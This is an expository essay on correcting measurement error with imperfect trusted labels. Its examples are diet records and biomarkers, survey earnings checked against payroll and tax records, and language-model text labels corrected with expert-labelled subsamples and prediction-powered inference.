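The diet records, treated so far as the truth, are also self-reports, and a woman who leaves snacks off a questionnaire may leave them off her record too. Kipnis, Carroll and colleagues, in *Implications of a new dietary measurement error model*, argue that records and 24-hour recalls (interviews about the previous day's food) probably contain biases specific to each person. If so, averaging many of a woman's records would not converge on her true intake.

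The effect on the slope follows from its definition. Let R be the recorded intake, equal to true intake X plus an error. The slope from regressing R on Z is the covariance of R and Z divided by the variance of Z. Since R has two parts, so does the covariance:

measured slope = λ + Cov(record error, questionnaire error) / Var(Z)

This assumes that the record's errors are unrelated to true intake. If they are also unrelated to the questionnaire's errors, the second term is zero and the measured slope is right on average, however noisy the records are. *Measurement Error Correction for Logistic Regression Models with an "Alloyed Gold Standard"* (Spiegelman, Schneeweiss and McDermott, 1997) proves this for regression calibration. An "alloyed" gold standard is a trusted measure that contains some error. The result is reassuring because trusted labels usually contain some error too.

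If the errors in the diet records and the questionnaire are positively correlated, the measured slope is too large, so the questionnaire appears more accurate than it is and the correction is too small. Even a weak correlation can have a noticeable effect. Suppose women's true fat intakes have a standard deviation of 14 g, the record errors have one of 8.3 g, and the questionnaire errors have one of 21 g. A correlation of 0.25 between the errors then adds about 0.09 to the slope, so the measured slope of 0.274 would consist of a true slope of 0.183 and 0.091 from the correlated errors. If the naive relative risk were 1.05, the researchers would correct it to 1.19 instead of 1.31.

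The same error would weaken the 1990 conclusion about saturated fat. If the true slope were a third smaller than the measured one, the corrected relative risk would be roughly 0.77, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.31 instead of 0.59 to 1.20. The data would still show no sign of harm, but the wider interval would rule out fewer possible values of the relative risk.

Errors in the records can also depend on true intake. If women who eat more also leave out more, the records understate the differences between women. This makes the slope too small and the correction too large, which can partly offset the effect of shared errors. Nobody can tell from the questionnaires and records alone which effect is larger.

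### Biomarkers and the dispute over diet records

Separating these effects requires a third measure whose errors don't depend on memory or self-presentation. The body excretes most of the nitrogen from the protein it consumes, so urinary nitrogen indicates protein intake regardless of what a person reports. *Empirical evidence of correlated biases in dietary assessment instruments and its implications* (Kipnis, Midthune and colleagues, 2001) used urinary nitrogen to test whether the errors in records and recalls are independent of the errors in questionnaires.

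The best-known test is the OPEN study (Observing Protein and Energy Nutrition), published in 2003. It compared food questionnaires and 24-hour recalls from 484 adults in Maryland with two biomarkers, urinary nitrogen for protein intake and doubly labelled water for energy use. The questionnaire was so inaccurate by these measures that a true relative risk of 2 for protein or energy intake would appear as 1.1 or less, which implies a slope of at most 0.14. The recalls shared some of the questionnaire's errors, so using them as the trusted measure understated the shrinkage of the relative risk by up to 60% for protein adjusted for energy.

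Adjusting for energy intake partly corrected for underreporting. If a woman reports 70% of everything she eats, her reported fat and calories are both 30% too low, but the share of her calories that comes from fat is correct. That share would be too low if she omitted only fatty foods. Even with energy adjustment, a true relative risk of 2 for protein would appear as about 1.3 in the OPEN study.

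Spiegelman and colleagues had already shown how to use a third measure. If it is correct on average and its errors are independent of those in the questionnaire and the records, regressing it on the questionnaire gives the true slope. Comparing this slope with the one from the records shows how much error the two self-reports share. Their paper derives estimates of the error correlation and a relative risk corrected for the errors in both self-reports. In their examples, which included physical activity, vitamin E and unsaturated fat, the correlations tended to be small. Even where they were moderate, the further correction made little difference to the relative risks. That finding depends on the third measure's errors being independent.

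Reports of fat intake are harder to check than reports of protein intake. Keogh and White list only total energy, protein, potassium and possibly sodium as having objective measures of absolute intake. Applying the OPEN results to the nurses' fat intake therefore requires assuming that people misreport fat much as they misreport protein. The OPEN study also tested recalls, whereas the nurses kept weighed records for four weeks.

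Spiegelman (2018), in *Much room for optimism on measuring diet, preventing cancer and cardiovascular disease*, defends the diet records in a dispute that had by then lasted two decades. One piece of evidence is that the questionnaire's energy-adjusted protein correlates about as well with biomarkers as with the records. If the records shared many of the questionnaire's errors, the questionnaire should correlate better with them than with the biomarkers. Reported fat intake also predicted blood triglyceride levels at least as strongly as expected from controlled feeding studies. This result is more relevant to the Nurses' Health Study, though triglycerides measure a response to fat and not the amount eaten.

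Spiegelman also compares questionnaire studies with randomised trials. They agree closely on Mediterranean diets and cardiovascular disease, with relative risks of 0.61 and 0.64. For low fat intake and breast cancer, the relative risk is 0.97 in questionnaire studies and 0.91 in a trial (0.83 to 1.01). The agreement on breast cancer is weaker evidence, because a questionnaire that masked a modest effect would also produce a figure near 1. The trial may have missed an effect too, since blood fats that respond to diet did not differ between its two groups at the end, which suggests that many participants did not keep to the low-fat diet. The case that shared errors distort energy and protein estimates is strong, but the size of these errors for fat remains uncertain.

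### Experts who share the raters' blind spot

An AI developer who checks hurried raters against experts faces the same risk. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are good, and 100 of the 300 bad ones contain a flaw that neither raters nor experts notice. If the experts judge every other answer correctly, they will pass 800. As the developer collects more expert verdicts, residual correction and the Rogan–Gladen formula will both converge on 80% good answers, although the true share is 70%.

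The raters will also look better than they are. If they catch 140 of the 200 bad answers that the experts can recognise, their measured specificity is 70%, but their true specificity is 140 of all 300 bad answers, or 47%. Phelps and Hutson (1995), in *Estimating diagnostic test accuracy using a "fuzzy gold standard"*, found the same pattern in simulations of medical tests. A test's accuracy could appear too high when its errors depended on errors in the gold standard, and it appeared too low when the errors were independent.

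Independent errors do harm here, unlike those in diet records, because the verdicts are pass-or-fail. A wrong verdict is always too low for a good answer and too high for a bad one, so the errors are always related to the truth. Experts who flip 10% of their verdicts at random would pass 66% of these answers instead of 70%. Numerical scores can avoid this problem if the experts' errors are as likely to be high as low at every level of quality.

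Experts who miss the same flaw will agree about the answer, so their agreement will not expose the blind spot. The counterpart of a biomarker is a check that does not depend on anyone's impression of the answer, such as running a program or planting known mistakes in the items that experts review. Beck and colleagues used planted mistakes to find what ordinary checkers miss, and a developer could test experts the same way. But planted mistakes reveal only the kinds of blind spot someone thought to test, and many tasks have no outcome to verify, just as fat intake has no biomarker equivalent to urinary nitrogen.

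## Survey earnings checked against one firm's payroll

A payroll is about as close as researchers can get to true earnings, so it largely avoids the problem with the nurses' diet records. But it covers only one employer's workers, which makes it weaker as a trusted set. In 1983, University of Michigan researchers interviewed employees of a large manufacturing company that had agreed to share its records, to test questions like those in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. *An Investigation of the Extent and Consequences of Measurement Error* (Duncan and Hill, 1985) analysed the first interviews, and *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (Bound, Brown and colleagues, 1989) added a second round from 1987.

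The researchers approached 534 employees, oversampling young and salaried workers, and interviewed 418 by telephone. In 1987 they reached 341 of them again and added 151 hourly workers. They compared the answers with the company's records and rechecked large discrepancies for coding mistakes.

### What the payroll and tax records showed

Most of the company's workers were men, and the main results concern them. For 1986, men paid by the hour reported earning 1.6% less on average than the payroll showed, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Individual errors were larger, accounting for 15% of the combined variance of errors and true earnings in 1982 and 30% in 1986.

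The errors also depended on true earnings. High earners tended to report too little and low earners too much, so a man who earned 10% more than a colleague reported only about 9% more in 1982 and 8% more in 1986. Bound and colleagues calculate that when earnings are the outcome under study, errors of this kind could make the estimated effect of another variable 10 to 17% too small. Purely random errors in earnings would leave that estimate correct on average.

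Workers were much less accurate on other questions. When the researchers divided reported annual earnings by reported hours, about two-thirds of the variance in the resulting hourly wage was error. Workers also reported only 34% of the 487 spells out of work that the company had recorded over the previous two and a half years.

Bound and Krueger (1989), in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, instead used a national survey, the Current Population Survey. They matched its answers about earnings in 1976 and 1977 to the payroll tax records that employers file with the Social Security Administration. Among men who earned less than the taxable maximum, reports for 1977 averaged 0.4% above the records, and women's reports averaged 1.7% below. More than 40% of each group reported earnings within 2.5% of the recorded figure. Men's errors again made the differences between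 high and low earners look smaller, while women's errors hardly did.

This trusted set was much broader than one company but was not a random sample. From 27,485 heads of household, Bound and Krueger ended up with 2,924 men and 465 women. Many people had no match in the tax records, and the researchers excluded others, including the self-employed and workers likely to receive tips. They also lost people whose answers about age, sex, race or education were inconsistent, and suspected that those who remained were more careful respondents than most. The tax records also showed earnings only up to the taxable maximum, which nearly half of the men had reached.

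### The bias that an unrepresentative trusted set leaves

The company's workers were unusual in that nearly all worked full time and all those paid by the hour belonged to a union. A typical man in the study reported earning about $29,700 in 1982, compared with $18,400 in the national panel. Mathiowetz, Brown and Bound, in *Measurement Error in Surveys of the Low-Income Population*, point out that reporting a year's earnings is much easier for someone with one steady job than for someone who has held three or four part-time jobs.

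To see when such differences matter, let Y be a person's true earnings, Z the reported figure, and e = Z − Y the error. Residual correction starts from the average report in the target population, which is the average truth plus the average error, and subtracts the trusted set's average error. Apart from sampling error, therefore,

corrected estimate − truth = (average e in the target population) − (average e in the trusted set)

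The correction works if the average reporting error is the same among the company's men as among men nationally, even if their earnings differ. The company's men reported earning 62% more than men nationally, so their payroll average would be a very poor estimate of national earnings.

The average error in reported earnings was −1.6% in the company study and +0.4% in the national match. Correcting the national reports using the company's payroll would leave a bias of 0.4 − (−1.6), or 2.0%, which is larger than the original 0.4%. Both averages are close enough to zero to be due to chance, and they come from different years, so this example illustrates the arithmetic but does not establish a real 2% bias.

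The corrected average is further from the truth than the raw one whenever the trusted set's average error has the opposite sign to the target population's, or is more than twice as large. The formula also explains why residual correction failed with the balanced trusted set of 100 good and 100 bad answers. The AI judge's pass rate was 2 points too high in the target population but 10 points too high in the balanced set, so the corrected estimate had a bias of −8 points and came out at 62% instead of 70%.

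When the trusted set is random, the two average errors differ only by chance. Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz (2001), in *Measurement error in survey data*, therefore recommend checking a random portion of major surveys instead of a separate convenience sample. Denmark makes this cheap, because a personal identification number links survey answers to tax registers. Kreiner, Lassen and Leth-Petersen (2015), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Survey Responses Using Administrative Register Data*, describe a survey that cost about $200,000 and covered 6,004 people, drawn at random from those who had a job at some point between 1998 and 2003. Its income reports were wrong on average, and the errors were larger than in the American company. This may be partly because the question covered all personal income, not just pay from one employer.

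### Reweighting by recorded traits

Researchers who cannot draw a random trusted set can sometimes adjust the one they have for groups it under-represents. In the company's data, Bound and colleagues found that workers with long spells of unemployment in 1982 tended to over-report that year's earnings, perhaps because they gave their pay for a typical year. A trusted set with too few laid-off workers would miss much of this error.

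Suppose, with invented figures, that laid-off workers over-report by $3,000 on average and everyone else under-reports by $500. Laid-off workers make up 30% of the target population but only 40 of the 400 people in the trusted set. If true earnings in the target population average $25,000, reported earnings average $25,550. The average error in the trusted set is −$150, so residual correction adds $150, raising the estimate to $25,700.

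Weighting each person in the trusted set by the density ratio corrects this mismatch. The ratio is that kind of person's share of the target population divided by their share of the trusted set. Each laid-off worker gets a weight of 0.30/0.10, or 3, and each of the others gets 0.70/0.90, or 0.78. The weighted average error is 0.30 × $3,000 − 0.70 × $500, or $550, and subtracting it gives the correct $25,000. However, weighting makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would be as precise, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If individual errors are equally variable in both groups, the 400 trusted labels have an effective sample size of about 277. Much more uneven weights can leave almost no usable information, which is a serious problem when training changes a model's responses.

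*Measurement Error Models with Auxiliary Data* (Chen, Hong and Tamer, 2005) sets out general conditions for this kind of correction. The main assumption is that, among people who give the same report and share any other recorded traits used in the correction, true earnings have the same distribution in the trusted set and the target population. The errors can then depend on true earnings in any way, and the trusted set can have a very different mix of people from the target population. The paper applies the method to returns to schooling, using a 1978 match between the Current Population Survey and Social Security records.

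*Semiparametric efficiency in GMM models with auxiliary data* (Chen, Hong and Tarozzi, 2008) compares weighting with prediction. To predict, a researcher uses the trusted set to estimate the average true value for each combination of report and traits, then averages these predictions over the target population. Both methods can reach the lowest possible variance in large samples, but prediction does so under milder conditions. Weighting needs every kind of person to have a reasonable chance of appearing in the trusted set, since otherwise a few people receive very large weights. If one kind of person is missing from the trusted set, neither method has data on that group's errors.

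Chen, Hong and Tarozzi also explain that a researcher can guarantee conditional equality by making the chance of choosing an item for the trusted set depend only on things recorded for every item. A developer could label equal numbers of answers that the AI judge passed and failed, because the judge's verdict is recorded for every answer. If the developer instead balances the trusted set by true quality, answers with the same verdict are no longer equally likely to be good in the two datasets.

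The table shows three corrections applied to the earlier example, in which 70% of answers are good and the judge passes 72%. If the experts checked 80 passed and 80 failed answers, they would find 70 of the passed answers and 20 of the failed ones good.

| Trusted set | Residual correction | Rogan–Gladen | Reweighting by the judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of good and bad answers | 62% | 70% | 58% |
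| Equal numbers of passed and failed answers | 78% | 91% | 70% |

Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's error rates on good and bad answers are the same in both datasets, while reweighting assumes that a given verdict is equally likely to be correct in both. A developer who knows how the trusted set was collected can choose between them.

The choice is harder with borrowed data, and it can reverse the direction of the correction. Among the company's men in 1982, the average error fell as true earnings rose but increased with reported earnings, because people who over-report by chance end up among the high reports. Men in the national panel reported much lower earnings than the company's men. Their average error would be about 5.6 percentage points higher than the company's if the same relation between error and true earnings applied to them, but about 3.6 points lower if the relation between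 error and reported earnings applied instead. Both calculations extend a straight line well beyond the company's typical earnings, and the payroll data can't be used to determine which is closer to the truth.

### When the trait is not recorded

Suppose that the national survey in the invented example asks about age but not layoffs, and that layoffs are equally common at every age within each dataset. Even if the researcher matches the ages perfectly, 10% of the trusted set and 30% of the target population will have lost work, so the corrected estimate stays $700 too high.

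Asking about layoffs would help less than one might expect, because people forget them. If one in three laid-off workers mentions the layoff, roughly the rate at which the company's workers recalled spells out of work, weighting by their answers reduces the bias only from $700 to about $480. Laid-off workers who don't mention it remain mixed in with the steadily employed, and they are still more common in the target population. (The company's workers were better at estimating their total time out of work in a year, so a survey could ask for that instead.)

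Sometimes the missing trait is a feature of the survey rather than of the people. Health researchers often correct self-reported weight and height by learning the relation between reported and measured values in one dataset and applying it to another. *Adjusting Body Mass for Measurement Error with Invalid Validation Data* (Courtemanche, Pinkston and Stewart, 2014) compared three nationally representative datasets and found that misreporting appears to change with the survey's context, which distorts the standard correction. For instance, people might answer more honestly if they expect to be weighed afterwards. Reweighting by age, sex or income cannot fix this, because everyone in the trusted set answered in one context and everyone in the target population answered in another. An AI judge may likewise treat short benchmark answers differently from long research reports, even when the topics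 match.

Epidemiologists use the term "transportability" for the assumption that errors carry over from one population to another. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* advises researchers to compare the two populations on factors related to the errors before applying a correction from one to the other. This comparison can reveal differences in recorded traits, but not in unrecorded ones.

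### Sensitivity analysis

A researcher who doesn't rely on the assumption can still state how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Let δ be the average error in the target population minus the average error in the trusted set, after any reweighting. By the formula above, the truth is the corrected estimate minus δ. The researcher chooses the largest plausible δ in either direction and reports the resulting range, widened by the usual margin for sampling error.

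Other validation studies can help to set that limit. According to *Measurement Error in Earnings Data in the Health and Retirement Study*, the average error in older Americans' reports for 1991 was 5.9% for men and 6.7% for women, far larger than in the company or the national tax match. In the invented example, a limit of 6% would be about $1,500, so the corrected estimate of $25,700 becomes a range of $24,200 to $27,200, which includes the true $25,000. The researcher could still claim that average earnings exceed $24,000, but not that they exceed $25,000, because that claim fails once the allowance for error reaches $700.

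The same calculation works for an AI model's pass rate. If the corrected rate is 78% and the developer requires 70%, the model qualifies unless the judge overrates the new answers by at least 8 points more than it overrated the trusted ones. People who disagree about whether the trusted set is representative can then debate whether an 8-point difference is plausible.

*Sensitivity to missing data assumptions* (Kline and Santos, 2013) extends this approach from averages to whole distributions. Kline and Santos studied US Census data in which some people's wages are missing. They measure how much the missing wages might differ from the observed ones by the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions among people with the same recorded traits. For example, if half of the observed wages in a group are below $20 an hour, a maximum gap of 5 percentage points means that between 45% and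 55% of the missing wages are too. They then calculate the tightest range of results compatible with each maximum gap. The rise in the returns to schooling between 1980 and 1990 was fairly robust, except among the lowest wages, but conclusions about changes between 1990 and 2000 were very sensitive to small differences between missing and observed wages.

The range widens as more of the true values are missing. If 20% of the wages in the example are missing, the share of all wages below $20 must lie between 49% and 51%. A trusted set might cover only 2% of the items. The same 5-point gap would then allow any share from about 45% to 55% without using the cheap labels.

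## Text coded by a language model and a hand-labelled subsample

Researchers who study text usually have every document in their target population, so they can draw a trusted set from it at random, unlike researchers who relied on one company's payroll. A typical project asks whether politicians from one party post more uncivil messages than those from another. Reading 100,000 posts would take too long, so the researchers have a language model label each post as civil or uncivil, then regress the labels on party. They may also have experts label a few hundred posts, often just to report the model's accuracy, but they can use those expert labels to correct the regression too.

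### How an accurate labeller biases a coefficient

Suppose that 20% of each party's posts are uncivil, and that the model labels 90% of each party's posts correctly. If its mistakes are all false alarms for party A and all misses for party B, it will label 30% of A's posts and 10% of B's as uncivil. The researchers would find a 20-point difference where none exists, and with 100,000 posts their confidence interval would be narrow. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, an econometric guide revised in 2025, give the general rule for a linear regression with the model's labels as the outcome:

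coefficient from the model's labels = true coefficient + coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same variables

A model that errs equally often in both parties also distorts the result. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, Youden's J is 0.8, and a true difference of 10 points appears as 8. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time.

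High accuracy can also be uninformative when the topic of interest is rare. In one of their tests on real data, GPT-3 labelled 90% of congressional bills correctly, but only one bill in ten concerned the topic, so a labeller that never chose it would also have scored 90%.

The choice of labeller can reverse a published finding. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) repeated a 2019 study of how Russian economic news attributes events to officials, using labels from eight language models. Two of the models reversed the conclusion, making officials appear more likely to be blamed for bad news than credited with good news. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023), the model's errors in coding interviews varied with interviewees' refugee status and the gender of their eldest child. One misleading effect changed sign when the researchers used a smaller model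 trained on expert labels.

Ludwig and colleagues asked five OpenAI models to classify financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts with each model. They then regressed the company's stock returns on each set of labels. Across the combinations of model and prompt, the coefficient on good news for ten-day returns ranged from −1.58 at the 5th percentile to 1.19 at the 95th. A researcher without trusted labels could keep trying prompts until one gave the desired answer.

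A majority vote among models removes only the errors they don't share. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, compared labels for about 2,900 tweets by members of Congress. On average, two language-model set-ups shared 52% of their combined errors, compared with about 13% if the errors had been independent. The five best set-ups all mislabelled the same 298 tweets.

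### From survey sampling to residual correction

Let y be the trusted label of a post (1 if uncivil, 0 if civil) and π the chance that the researchers choose it for an expert to read. Survey statisticians weight each chosen item by 1/π, because an item with a one-in-ten chance represents ten items. If R is 1 for chosen posts and 0 for the rest, the estimated share of uncivil posts among all N posts is

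(1/N) Σ R × y/π

Over repeated draws, R equals 1 a fraction π of the time, so each term averages y and the estimate is correct on average. But it makes no use of the cheap labels. To include them, split each trusted label into a prediction g, which exists for every post, and the gap between the two: y = g + (y − g). The researchers can calculate the average prediction exactly, so they need the sample only to estimate the average gap:

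(1/N) Σ g + (1/N) Σ R × (y − g)/π

If every post has the same chance of selection and experts read n of the N posts, π is n/N and the second term becomes the plain average gap in the trusted set. This is residual correction, which is more precise than using the trusted labels alone if the gaps vary less than the labels do. Researchers can tune how much weight the predictions get.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) traces the modern versions of this correction to a 1994 paper on missing data by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao. Here, the missing data are the trusted labels of unread posts, and the researchers know why they are missing because they chose which posts to leave out. The prediction can then use anything recorded for every post, and the same correction applies to each of the averages used to calculate a regression.

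The difference between two parties, for instance, is a difference between two averages. In the invented example, the average gap in a large trusted set would be −10 points for party A and +10 for party B, and correcting for these gaps returns both parties to 20%. The correction can differ between the groups being compared, unlike in the nurses' study.

The headlines need a further step because the model's label is an explanatory variable. The average return after good news is the average of label × return, divided by the average label. Researchers can use the expert-labelled headlines to apply residual correction to the numerator and the denominator separately.

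### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues use this correction to compute a new value for each document. Their method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), has three steps.

1. The researchers train a statistical model on the hand-labelled documents to predict the trusted label from the language model's label and other recorded features. They divide the documents into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others. Otherwise, the statistical model could memorise the trusted labels, and the gaps would look too small.
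2. They calculate a corrected value for every document: g + (R/π) × (y − g). An unread document keeps its prediction.
3. They run the regression with the corrected values as the outcome.

In an example with five posts, the researchers give each post that the language model flagged as uncivil a 1/2 chance of being read by an expert, and each of the others a 1/4 chance. The table shows each post's corrected value if an expert reads it and if no expert does, along with the average of that value over repeated draws of the subsample, with the predictions held fixed.

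| Post | Prediction | Trusted label | Chance of reading | Value if unread | Value if read | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

Averaged over all possible draws, a post's corrected value always equals its trusted label. For post 2, half of the draws give 0.8 and half give −0.8, so the average is 0. A single draw can still be far off. If the experts read posts 2 and 5, the five corrected values average 0.08, although the true share is 0.4 and the uncorrected predictions average 0.56. With thousands of documents and hundreds of expert labels, these chance errors largely cancel.

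If the prediction for post 1 were 0 instead of 0.9, its corrected value would be 0 when unread and 0 + 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 when read, which still averages 1. In general, the average is g + (π/π) × (y − g), which equals y whatever the value of g. The corrected values are therefore right on average however bad the labeller is, but they vary more when its predictions are worse. Here they are 0 or 2, compared with 0.9 or 1.1 for the good prediction, and this extra variation widens the researchers' intervals.

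The cancellation works only if the researchers divide by each post's true chance of selection. Suppose the experts skip half of the posts they find difficult, post 2 is one of the difficult posts, and the researchers don't notice. Post 2's actual chance is then 1/4, but the researchers still divide by 1/2. Its corrected value averages 0.4 instead of 0, halfway between the truth and the faulty prediction. If a post has no chance of selection, its prediction is never corrected.

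Controlling the sampling therefore replaces any assumption about how the model errs. Egami and colleagues require only that the researcher know each document's chance of selection and keep it above zero. The requirement rules out a trusted set borrowed from elsewhere, and a target population whose documents arrive after the labelling is finished. Egami and Shin place a 2025 method by Carlson and Dell, called MAR-S, in the same family, with the same control over sampling and the same freedom from assumptions about the AI's errors. On that account it shares DSL's weakness too, since both need high-quality trusted labels. (Egami and Shin propose a method that does without them.)

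### How the correction performed

Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets in which every document already had a human label, so they could hide most of the labels and compare each estimate with the truth. In the largest test, they drew samples of 10,000 congressional bills and estimated how the sponsor's chamber, party and ideology related to whether a bill concerned the macroeconomy. Only DSL and the method that used just the hand labels produced estimates with low bias and intervals that contained the truth about 95% of the time. When half the bills were about the macroeconomy, DSL's typical error was 14% lower than that of the hand labels alone. The difference rose to 31% when GPT-3's prompt included five examples.

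The other 17 tests estimated how common each category was, using 100 hand labels and the predictions of Flan-UL2, an early open model. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points for four of these tests.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Model's labels alone | 100 hand labels alone | DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
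| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

On the misinformation data, DSL was about as precise as using 135 hand labels alone. On the toxicity data, where the model did little better than guessing, DSL improved precision by about as much as four extra hand labels would have. On the emotion task, estimates from the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, as can also happen when they are compared with Rogan–Gladen estimates, but their 95% intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

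Researchers can also skip the last correction and run the regression on the predictions g. On the congressional bills, this gave a smaller typical error than DSL, but the estimates were biased and their confidence intervals had poor coverage. Egami and colleagues accept that it may be the better choice for someone who wants the smallest error and doesn't need a valid confidence interval.

Ludwig and colleagues use a simpler version of the correction and are more optimistic about its precision. They regress the model's labels on the variables of interest, regress the model's errors in the trusted set on the same variables, and subtract the second coefficient from the first. In their simulations, they drew 5,000 congressional bills, revealed the trusted labels of 250, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, variable, model and prompt. The median coverage of the uncorrected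 95% intervals was between 78% and 92%, depending on the model, and coverage fell below 40% for the worst combinations. After correction, the median was about 93% for every model. The corrected coefficient always had a smaller mean squared error than the coefficient estimated from the 250 trusted labels alone, and results were similar with 125 trusted labels.

Their formula shows that the correction improves on using the trusted labels alone only if the model is accurate enough. Congressional bills may also be an unusually easy case. When given the first half of each of 10,000 bill descriptions, GPT-4o completed 344 of them word for word, so it had probably seen this material in training. A correction based on a random trusted set is still valid despite this exposure, but the model may label unfamiliar documents less accurately, which would make the gain smaller.

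The correction also gives researchers much less reason to search through prompts for a favourable result. After correction, every combination of model and prompt estimates the same quantity, so the choice mainly affects precision. A researcher could still try many combinations and report the most favourable estimate, because each estimate contains random error.

### How many hand labels are enough

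Most of these guarantees hold only as the samples grow large. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared DSL at realistic sample sizes with prediction-powered inference, which uses the language model's labels as the predictions. They used four datasets and four labellers, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and estimated logistic regressions with four explanatory variables. They started at 200 expert labels because the corrections were unstable below that, and repeated each test 250 times.

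On average across the datasets, both methods were more accurate than the expert labels alone, and DSL was usually the better of the two. But on a misinformation dataset, DSL did worse than the expert labels alone at every sample size, and Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not find the cause. A developer could not have predicted the failure from how well the language model agreed with the experts.

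Smaller trusted sets can work for simpler questions. *Debiasing LLM Annotations in Low-Sample Regimes*, a thesis from Gothenburg, tested 20 to 200 labels on four yes-or-no tasks and found that correction reduced the error even with 20. The improvement was most reliable for estimating the share of documents in a category and for linear regression. Logistic regression did worse because, with so few labels, it needed a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, which added bias.

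*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports more discouraging results. With 100 or 1,000 human labels, DSL and a related correction reduced false findings to about the rate of the human labels alone. But they missed real effects more often than a naive mixture of human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. Part of this difference is probably because the naive mixture's confidence intervals are too narrow, so it reports effects more readily and misses fewer of them. That doesn't explain how the corrections compare with human labels alone. The paper recommends using human labels alone as the best compromise between false findings and missed ones.

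Yang (2025) reports a similar loss of precision from a project that relabelled the data of 14 published political science papers with 15 language models. DSL reduced the bias, but often increased the standard errors so much that it was worthwhile only with a large trusted set.

Some of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. For example, suppose the two parties' true rates of uncivil posts differ by 5 percentage points and average 20%. Suppose also that the model mislabels 10% of the posts, with false alarms and misses equally common in each party, and that the experts read the same number of posts from each party.

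| Trusted labels | Margin of error, trusted labels alone | Margin of error, residual correction | Chance that the corrected estimate detects the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.1 points | 8.8 points | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5.0 points | 3.9 points | 70% |

With 200 labels, the correction already meets the standard that Ludwig and colleagues apply, which is to be more precise than the trusted labels alone. But it would still miss a 5-point difference four times in five. A developer comparing how often an AI model fails on two kinds of task would have the same problem, so the number of labels should depend on the smallest difference that matters.

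Better predictions can reduce that number. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that DSL, with 10 or 20% of the documents hand-labelled, restored valid estimates but widened the intervals. They recovered much of the lost precision by combining several open-weight models. Combining different kinds of models helps most, because similar models make the same mistakes. RoBERTa, a smaller and older type of model that they trained on labelled tweets, was right about 182 of the 298 tweets that all five language-model set-ups got wrong. A majority vote would have discarded those correct answers, but a prediction model trained on expert labels can learn when to give RoBERTa more weight.

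Collecting more expert labels cannot correct the experts' own errors. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* examines language-model labels of advertisements and warns that, where human raters disagree most, a correction can move the estimate towards the raters' errors.

The corrected values are also poor labels for individual documents, and Egami and colleagues exclude this use. Posts 1 and 3 in the table are both uncivil, but if an expert reads only post 3, post 3 gets a value of 1.4 and post 1 gets 0.9. If the expert reads only post 1, post 1 gets 1.1 and post 3 gets 0.6. The values are correct on average, but someone who picked the posts with the highest values would partly be picking the ones an expert happened to read.

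## How many trusted labels an AI judge can save

Since 2023, machine-learning researchers have called residual correction "prediction-powered inference", although Chaganty, Mussman and Liang proposed an essentially equivalent method for automatic scores of language systems in 2018. In the earlier example, with 200 trusted labels and a judge's verdicts on 10,000 other answers, the correction narrows the developer's margin of error only from 6.4 points to 5.6. The developer can narrow it further by giving the judge less weight. The size of this improvement depends on the correlation between the judge's labels and the trusted ones, and it has a firm limit when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades.

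### The best weight for the judge's labels

*PPI++* (2023) adds a tuning weight, λ, to the correction. For a model's pass rate, the estimate is

trusted mean + λ × (judge's mean on the large dataset − judge's mean on the trusted set)

If the trusted set is random, its mean is already right on average. The term in brackets is the difference between the judge's pass rates on two random samples from the same source, so it averages zero. Any fixed λ therefore gives an unbiased estimate and affects only its precision. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives residual correction. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides the difference by Youden's J, which is the same as setting λ to 1/J.

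To find the best λ, let Y be the true label of an answer (1 if good, 0 if bad), F the judge's label, and m the number of trusted labels. With unlimited cheap labels, the judge's mean on the large dataset has no sampling error, so all the chance error comes from the average of Y − λF in the trusted set. Its variance is

[ Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² Var(F) ] / m

This is a quadratic in λ, with its minimum at λ = Cov(Y, F)/Var(F). Substituting that value gives

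(1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)/m

where ρ is the correlation between Y and F. Since Var(Y)/m is the variance of the trusted labels alone, the judge removes a share ρ² of it. The m trusted labels then do the work of m/(1 − ρ²).

In the example, 70% of answers are good, the judge passes 72%, and 63% are both good and passed. The covariance is 0.63 − 0.70 × 0.72, or 0.126. The variances are 0.21 for the true labels and 0.2016 for the judge's. The best λ is therefore 0.625 and ρ² is 0.375, so 200 trusted labels combined with the judge's labels give an estimate as precise as 320 trusted labels alone.

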